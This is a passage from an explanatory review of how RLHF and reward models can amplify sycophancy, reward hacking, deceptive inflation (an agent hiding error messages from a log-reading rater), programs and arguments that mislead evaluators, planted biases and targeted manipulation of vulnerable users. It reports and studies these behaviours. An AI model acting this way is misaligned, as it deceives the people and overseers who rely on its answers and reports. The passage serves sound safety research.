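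Training then amplifies the raters' modest preference. Suppose raters favour the answer that agrees with a mistaken user by 60 to 40, which gives that answer a reward advantage of about 0.4. If the reference policy corrects the user nine times in ten and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The trained policy therefore gives the wrong answer 86% of the time.

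A bias changes which answer wins only if it outweighs the difference in quality, so b must exceed 0.6 in this example. But raters can respond only to the quality they notice. If they can't check the facts and notice only half of the difference, the wrong answer wins 67% of comparisons with the same b. The same bias therefore does more damage on questions that raters find hard.

Most prompts have many possible answers, and some ways of agreeing are more convincing than others. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model favours agreement on average when the average log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses) of agreeing answers against correcting ones is positive. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten each beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it loses 99% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.4 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so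 the average is slightly negative, and the reward model scores agreement below correction on average even though agreement usually wins. Very light training would make the policy slightly less sycophantic, but stronger training would make it more sycophantic, because the highest-scoring answers still agree with the user.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied rater bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive the answers were. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature mattered to the raters. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many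 as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.24. With that value, the wrong answer in the worked case would win only 41% of comparisons. The true weights may be somewhat larger, because the statistical method pulled all the estimates towards zero. But a bias of about this size would mainly change the outcome when two answers otherwise seem almost equally good.

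Raters did worse when the wrong answer was very persuasive. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write 4,096 answers meant to agree with it convincingly, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored below it 45% of the time.

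Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they probably chose the wrong answers because they found them convincing, not because they wanted to please anyone. The experiment shows how raters respond to unusually persuasive errors, but not how often a model would make such errors without being instructed to.

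When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But during reinforcement learning with the same reward model, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they said they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when this training began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

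Assistants at that time were easy to sway. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid in three datasets, including HH-RLHF. In validation tests, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

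| Dataset | Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable. In HH-RLHF, for example, the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter.

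Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with a lead of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. A general human liking for flattery would not explain why the datasets differ so much.

One possible reason is who does the judging. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because they may hold the mistaken belief it contains. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who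 wrote the prompt.

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong thing even from reasonable preferences. If most users in a dataset are right, responses that agree with them are usually also better, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the three datasets. This would be a case of causal Goodhart, in which the policy learns to agree more often without being correct more often. It would also explain how a reward model could be more sycophantic than its raters.

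### Sycophancy in recent models

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which users said things like "I believe the answer is X" when X was wrong. Models from seven families agreed with them 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing. They counted a response as a failure if it didn't challenge a claim that needed correcting, and failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. They describe the test as a measure of how models respond to particular pressures, so the rates don't show how often users meet sycophancy in practice. But the lowest rate shows that a model can avoid almost all of these failures. Companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders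 to tell how much of the difference between models comes from human feedback.

Models failed most often when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed most open to it. Raters in the preference datasets also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. This is consistent with models having learned the habit from raters, although ordinary politeness in the text that models first learn from could produce the same pattern.

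A model's sycophancy also depends on the information it has about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average failure rate by 7 percentage points. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

Shapira and colleagues found that the reward models they tested favoured agreement on only a minority of prompts. Even so, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

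Designers can also introduce a bias towards sycophancy without using human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write instructions for an AI judge that would reward values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but Claude's instructions for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

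For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately with a judge instructed to emphasise the value and with a judge instructed to favour its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models failed to challenge mistaken users 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. This gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing when training ended. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant instruction can produce sycophancy, but not how common this is.

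### When raters see only part of the work

Unbiased raters can still reward the wrong behaviour if they don't see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case mathematically. In the model, the agent has full information about its environment, while the rater sees only a record, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the record that suggests the better outcome. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater.

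Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the rater estimates it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the agent's work, counting zero whenever they don't, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that RLHF produces has a lower J but a higher J_obs. This is possible only if E⁺ − E⁻ is higher, so either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. Lang and colleagues name these two failures:

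- *Deceptive inflation* means that the rater overestimates the agent's work more than before, and the agent looks better overall.
- *Overjustification* means that the rater underestimates the agent's work less than before, but the work itself has become worse. The agent has spent too much effort on proving what it did.

At least one of the two must occur whenever the same events always leave the same record.

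In Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer while a rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time. A successful installation is worth 3, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −3, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing.

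If the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the agent hid a failure and a two-in-three chance that it never tried. The rater therefore values a log with no message at (1/3)·(−3) + (2/3)·0 = −1.

| Agent's policy | True value if it works | True value if it fails | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
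| Hide errors | 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the rater put the chance of a hidden failure below two-thirds, RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors. The rater's belief is reasonable given the log, but it is mistaken because the rater doesn't know how this particular agent behaves. A rater who knew that the agent always hid its failures would value a silent log at −3 and would no longer be misled. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object is another case of deceptive inflation.

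Making raters more suspicious can cause overjustification instead. In a second example, the agent's task is to install a software package, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the rater dislikes reading one. Lang and colleagues simulated a rater who thought that silence meant success only 10% of the time, and the agent learned to produce the detailed log. When they raised this figure to 90%, the agent skipped the installation, because doing nothing also left no message. Neither rater taught the agent the best policy, which was to install the package with ordinary logging.

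Sometimes the raters' comparisons don't contain enough information to identify the right behaviour. In the graphics example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. So even a designer who knew exactly what the raters believed could not tell from their comparisons how much worse they would consider a successful installation with that setting.

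All these examples use simulated raters whose beliefs follow a simple formula. They show that the two failures follow from the assumptions, but measuring how often real training misleads people requires experiments with people.

### Testing whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each answer.

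The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

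For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained the policy once against a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and once against a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

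| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after RLHF, although the answers were correct about as often as before. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. These figures count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

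The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both versions on QuALITY, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most of them also made more errors after the training, though with only ten programmers the evidence for APPS was borderline (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

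Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easier to find.

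### A challenge to the result

Wen and colleagues presented these as effects of a standard RLHF pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the pipeline was far from standard. They examined the code and found two serious problems with the QuALITY experiments.

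First, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument they were scoring, so they could not check the argument against the story. Second, during training the policy received only a short piece of each story, cut off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess these shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of them did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

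The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference in quality in the comparison formula had almost disappeared, so the reward depended almost entirely on how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

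They then fixed these problems and reran the experiment with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy write its argument before its answer. This time, as the reward rose, accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. An appendix to the post instead reports a rise from 36% to 70%.

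It is less clear which change stopped the reward hacking. When Chandna and colleagues put the two faults back but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, as they had expected. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the reward hacking had not returned. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the reward hacking, which may also have depended on the older model or on the order in which it wrote its answer and argument.

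The original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose. A reward model without the story was meant to reflect real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. The researchers added that many developers also shorten long texts because they lack the computing power to process them, and they stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

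This is a reasonable defence of an experiment on poorly informed evaluators. But the paper mentioned neither restriction, and readers would have taken its results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The reward model also had less information than the people in the study, who could consult the passage for three minutes.

Chandna and colleagues' critique is limited because they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They showed that a better-informed policy becomes more accurate, but not whether its remaining errors mislead people more or less than before. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problems, because it was not given the story either, but they did not test this.

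The programming experiment is less affected. The training setup cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits, so the 18.3-point rise has not been refuted, but it may be inflated. The rise also has a simpler explanation than learned deception. The reward copied the evaluators' habit of running a few easy tests, so a policy trained on it will produce programs that get past people who rely on those tests.

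The critique also doesn't invalidate the human judgments. People who had access to the story accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, even though those models had never trained on these people's reactions. A policy can therefore learn from an automated proxy to write errors that human evaluators miss. The QuALITY experiments show this when the proxy can't check the answer, which is an extreme case of the partial observation that Lang and colleagues describe. They don't show that it happens when both the policy and the reward model have the information they need, and the 24.1-point rise is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

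## What errors do reward models add of their own?

The reward models in the QuALITY experiments were not given the story, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. Missing context is one reason a reward model may score answers on something raters didn't care about. A reward model may also give higher scores for features that merely tend to accompany good answers, especially if its data contain few bad answers with the same features.

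### How the wrong feature earns credit

Suppose raters choose on quality alone, but answers written as lists happen to be better on average by an amount δ. A reward model can't measure quality exactly. It has only a noisy reading of it, m, which equals the true quality plus an error. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of an answer's quality is

w·m + (1 − w)·δ·s, with w = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

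where s is 1 for a list and 0 for ordinary prose, and Var(quality) is the variance among answers with the same format.

This has the same form as the score learned from biased raters, q + b·s, although no rater here cared about lists. If δ = 1 and the error varies as much as quality does, a list gets a bonus of 0.5 points. The bonus makes predictions more accurate on the original data, but a policy can also get it by turning a paragraph into a list without improving the answer. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of the list version by exp(5), or about 150.

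Collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the bonus, because the correlation in the data is real. The bonus shrinks if the model gets better at measuring quality, which brings w closer to 1. It also shrinks if the data include enough weak lists that lost to good paragraphs, because those pairs reduce δ. When context is missing, the error is large and w is close to 0, so nearly the whole score comes from features like format and tone.

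In real preference data, annotators' choices correlate with features such as lists and jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures alone don't show whether annotators liked the lists and jargon or something else about those answers.

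### Testing reward models on edited answers

To separate the two possibilities, Bharadwaj and colleagues changed one feature of an answer at a time and asked people to judge the result. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of a feature, such as jargon, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other because comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the jargon with any other changes that rewriting causes.

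They made 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. When the reward model favours the edited answer but most of the judges don't, the error is probably the model's own.

The researchers tested four reward models trained on Skywork and three commercial language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely between features:

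- *Lists.* The models favoured the list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. Most of this preference is therefore one that people share.
- *Jargon and vagueness.* The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, so tossing a coin would have matched human judgment better. In one example of added jargon, exercise no longer helps blood pressure but "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".
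- *Length.* The models favoured the padded answer 60.1% of the time, and the reward models often disagreed with people about which version was better.
- *Sycophancy.* The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but often not on the same pairs.

The sycophancy result shows why the researchers needed to compare judgments pair by pair. Two judges who each pick the flattering answer half the time have the same average rate, even if they disagree about every pair.

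Some of the disagreement has causes other than reward model error. If each rater recognises the better answer 80% of the time, a majority of three is still wrong in about 10% of cases, and even a perfect model would disagree with the majority in those cases. The people who judged the edited pairs were also not the annotators whose choices trained the models, so the two groups may have had different tastes. But these explanations don't easily account for disagreement above 50%. Across the edited pairs, a strong reward model tended to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose the one with less (−0.12).

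### Searching for errors nobody has listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. Two methods from 2026 search for biases without such a list, one by examining a reward model's scores and the other by examining preference data.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to explain why a particular reward model scores one answer above another. Each explainer proposes specific behaviours that might account for the difference. To check a proposal, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. *RewardExplainer* then trains the explainers further on these results.

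Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both checks when tested on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. For GPT-4o, which did not have this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. A plausible explanation of a reward model's score is therefore more likely to fail a test than pass it.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the appearance of reasoning can raise a reward model's score. Two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 were both wrong, since the solution is v = −1. RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, gave 4.8 points to the answer that worked through several steps to reach v = 24, and 2.4 to the one that only stated v = 4 with 95% confidence. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Even restating the equation before solving it raised the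 short answer's score by 0.7 points.

From 50 pairs scored by the same reward model, He and colleagues identified six behaviours that may earn undeserved reward:

- padding an answer with repetition;
- using polished or technical wording, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy";
- repeating details from the user's own message;
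- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about;
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows;
- attaching precise-looking confidence figures.

These are suspected biases. The checks show that a behaviour affects scores, but only fresh human judgments can show whether people would respond the same way. Some of the behaviours can also be useful. For example, a justified confidence figure makes an answer better.

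In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points". Each pattern is written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The code runs on every example, and a statistical test keeps the patterns associated with a label. These patterns must pass again on examples held back from the first test.

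A pattern in the data may have no effect on a model trained on it. UNMASK therefore edits the pattern out of examples, keeps the correct label the same, and tests whether a trained model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on two text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One classifier relied on nine of the ten strongest patterns in the data, and the other relied on six. The strongest pattern, which raised the odds of one label tenfold, had no significant effect on either classifier, though this test had only 27 examples.

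The researchers also applied the search to RewardBench2, a benchmark for testing reward models. They didn't test any reward model this time, so the results show only which shortcuts the benchmark's data would reward or punish.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Share of answers with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request involving personal information | 100% preferred |
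| Safety | "Sorry" or another apology | 89% preferred |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve step by step" | 86% preferred |
| Factuality | Section headers | 47% preferred |
| Focus | More than 300 words | 82% rejected |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 81% rejected |

Headers matter more than their figure suggests, because the reported odds ratio of 2.83 implies that only about 24% of answers without headers were preferred. In the safety examples, refusing is often right, and the apology just accompanies the refusal. A reward model that favored the apology would do well on this part of the benchmark, but it could then train a chatbot to refuse harmless requests. One that favored the stock opening in mathematics would often pick the right answer without checking any mathematics.

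Long answers and answers with lists were usually rejected in the Focus examples, but the models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favoured both. A feature can therefore accompany good answers in one dataset and bad answers in another, and a reward model that learned from the first will make errors on the second.

The two methods are likely to find different biases. UNMASK can test only patterns that code can detect, such as particular words, lengths and counts, so it would miss a change from plain to pretentious wording unless the change followed a fixed pattern. RewardExplainer can describe such a change, but its checks are reliable only if a language model can make the change without altering anything else that matters.

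### Language models as judges

Developers can ask a general language model to score answers against written instructions, instead of training a reward model on comparisons. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this scoring as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without exact answers, but warns that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

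A language model acting as a judge can have biases that people and ordinary reward models lack. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. The judges' preferences on length and vagueness also differed sharply from people's.

Reward models also make some errors that no person checking answers would make, so they can't have copied them from human preferences. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported that language models asked to check answers against a reference solution sometimes accepted a response that contained only a generic opening like "Thought process:" or a punctuation mark such as a colon.

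A hypothesis based on the formula for correlated features fits these errors. In the text that a language model learns from, a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step" usually comes before a serious attempt at a solution. When the solution is missing, the judge has almost no evidence of its quality, so w is close to 0 and the score depends on what usually follows such an opening. A person would treat the missing solution as a failure, but a judge will do so only if it has been trained or instructed to, and it has probably seen few empty answers presented as finished work.

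Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem, because people and chatbots rarely submit a lone colon as an answer. A judge could agree with human graders on every realistic answer and still accept a colon. But during reinforcement learning, a policy may produce such a response by chance and learn to use it.

### Planting a bias to see how a policy finds it

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe the true quality of an answer directly. The experiments with planted biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoid both problems. One language model gives each answer a clean score against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and another checks for a chosen shortcut. The policy is trained on

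biased score = clean score + α·b,

where b is 1 if the answer contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. The main experiments used α = 0.5, a large bonus given that the researchers counted any clean score above 0.5 as success.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and tested four reward biases on each. The biases favored particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of task and bias.

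The researchers call how soon this happens *discoverability*, and they measure it by the training step at which exploitation begins. They count exploitation as having begun once the average gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the shortcut have both passed set thresholds. *Exploitability* is how fast the biased score then grows as the policy uses the shortcut more.

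To explain discoverability, they examined answers from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. They divided the odds that a successful answer contained the shortcut by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio below 1 means the shortcut was more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
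| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the policy found shortcuts with higher odds ratios sooner. The researchers suggest that training for quality also reinforces a shortcut that appears in good answers. But the highest ratios are barely above 1, so these shortcuts were hardly more common in good answers than in bad ones. A simpler explanation is that training for quality discouraged self-praise because it usually came with worse answers, but did little to discourage the other shortcuts. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how often the policy used each shortcut at the start.

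Once exploitation began, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. The researchers think the format spread more slowly because it was harder for the policy to produce. When they asked the original model directly for each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time with the particular words, 99% with blessings, 95% with self-praise and only 66% with the format. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made little difference, as the format still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. These results support their explanation, but the evidence is limited because only one bias spread slowly.

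Self-praise was the hardest shortcut to discover and did the most damage. On a separate instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7, a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the one trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model judges the answers, the self-praising model scored higher than the one trained without the bias, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit. If so, using one language model to check another's judgments can hide the problem.

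The same experiments tested methods for detecting exploitation in training records. The researchers built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, without seeing the clean score or any information about the planted bias. Its best version estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because a self-praising answer can look harmless until one sees how common such answers have become.

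### When a policy shapes its own preference data

The correlations described so far came from existing data. In RLHF, however, the policy often generates the answers that people compare, so its own tendencies determine which features accompany quality. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen a behaviour that no rater wanted.

Suppose a model's best answers tend to promote a certain brand and its answers without the brand are poor. Raters choose the better answers, and each comparison records which answer they chose but not why. The reward model therefore learns to reward both brand promotion and quality, and training makes both more common. This can happen even if the policy has no information about its training, although the word "tampering" suggests that it needs some.

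The main experiment used the word "AI" as the unwanted feature. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that included "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the best and worst answer to each prompt.

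Only the winning answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of these pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.12%, or about six pairs. The reward model therefore had almost no examples of an answer with the word losing to one without it. When people judged answers in the same way, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%, so the imbalance didn't depend on using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

The researchers then compared similar answers that differed mainly in whether they contained "AI". The reward model gave the version with "AI" a higher score 76.9% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which had supplied the reward model's labels, preferred the version without it 79.4% of the time.

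Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers to be better, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded. The same selection method strengthened nine other planted behaviours, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

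Part of this effect comes from the policy rather than from errors in the reward model. Hahm and colleagues also selected answers with four independent reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. The word still became more common, because the policy's better answers contained it. Selecting answers with a perfect measure of quality would have the same effect if the policy could write well only in a biased way.

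A version of the experiment without the trigger phrase shows how strong this selection can be. The model used the word in 45.4% of its answers to any prompt. If an answer with the word always had the highest score, the selected answer would contain it whenever at least one of the N candidates did. Assuming the same rate for every prompt, this has probability

1 − (1 − 0.454)^N,

which is 70% for two candidates, 91% for four and 99% for eight. The observed rates were 65%, 82% and 94%, not far below this limit.

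To isolate the reward models' contribution, the researchers took reward models trained on the biased comparisons and used them to train two ordinary models, whose use of the word "AI" had no link to the quality of their answers. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. The reward models' errors were therefore enough to spread the behaviour to new models, but the increase was far smaller than in the model built to link the word with quality.

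Hahm and colleagues created that link deliberately, and they leave open whether one this strong arises in normal training. When they made the answers with "AI" only slightly better than the others, selecting the best of 16 still raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%. When the answers were almost equal in quality, the frequency didn't rise. In another test, they mixed the biased comparisons into ordinary preference data. With only 5% of the data biased, the frequency rose about as much as it did with the fully biased dataset.

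Style and quality are often weakly correlated, as the lists in Skywork suggest, so milder versions of this effect are plausible in ordinary RLHF. The extreme version would be easier to produce on purpose. Someone who controlled the example answers used before RLHF could make the good ones promote a product. Honest raters would then reinforce the promotion by choosing the better answers.

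## What changes when an agent is trained on its users' reactions?

Paid raters usually judge an answer to someone else's question and then move on. Users ask about their own lives, may act on the reply, and often come back the next day. A chatbot that learns from users' reactions can therefore raise its score by changing the user as well as the answer. For example, it can make someone more confident in a bad plan, or hide a failure until after they click thumbs-up.

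Users also reveal more about themselves than raters usually do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The main exception is when raters chat with the model themselves. A user's messages show their opinions, mood and worries, and some chatbots remember these details between conversations.

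Developers still have good reasons to want this feedback. It is free, it arrives continuously, and it helps them fit the chatbot to different people's needs.

### Why a small group of users is enough

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a harmful urge, such as going back to a drug. Most approve of honest advice, but a few approve only if the chatbot encourages them to act on the urge. Williams and colleagues call users *gameable* if an agent can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The table gives invented approval scores for three policies.

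| Policy | Gameable user | Any other user | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

If the policy can't tell gameable users from the others, honest advice scores better than encouragement unless more than half of the users are gameable. If it can tell them apart, targeting the gameable users always scores best, though when they make up 2% of users, this raises the average score by only 0.014.

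To see why their number doesn't matter, let c stand for what the policy can observe about a user and p(c) for the share of users who look like that. The average reward is

Σ p(c) · Σ π(y|c) · r(c, y),

where the first sum runs over kinds of user and the second over answers. The policy can choose its answers separately for each c, so it maximises the total by maximising each term. A small p(c) makes a term smaller but doesn't change which answer is best. The same is true with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy is

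π(y|c) = π_ref(y|c) · exp( r(c, y) / β ) / Z(c),

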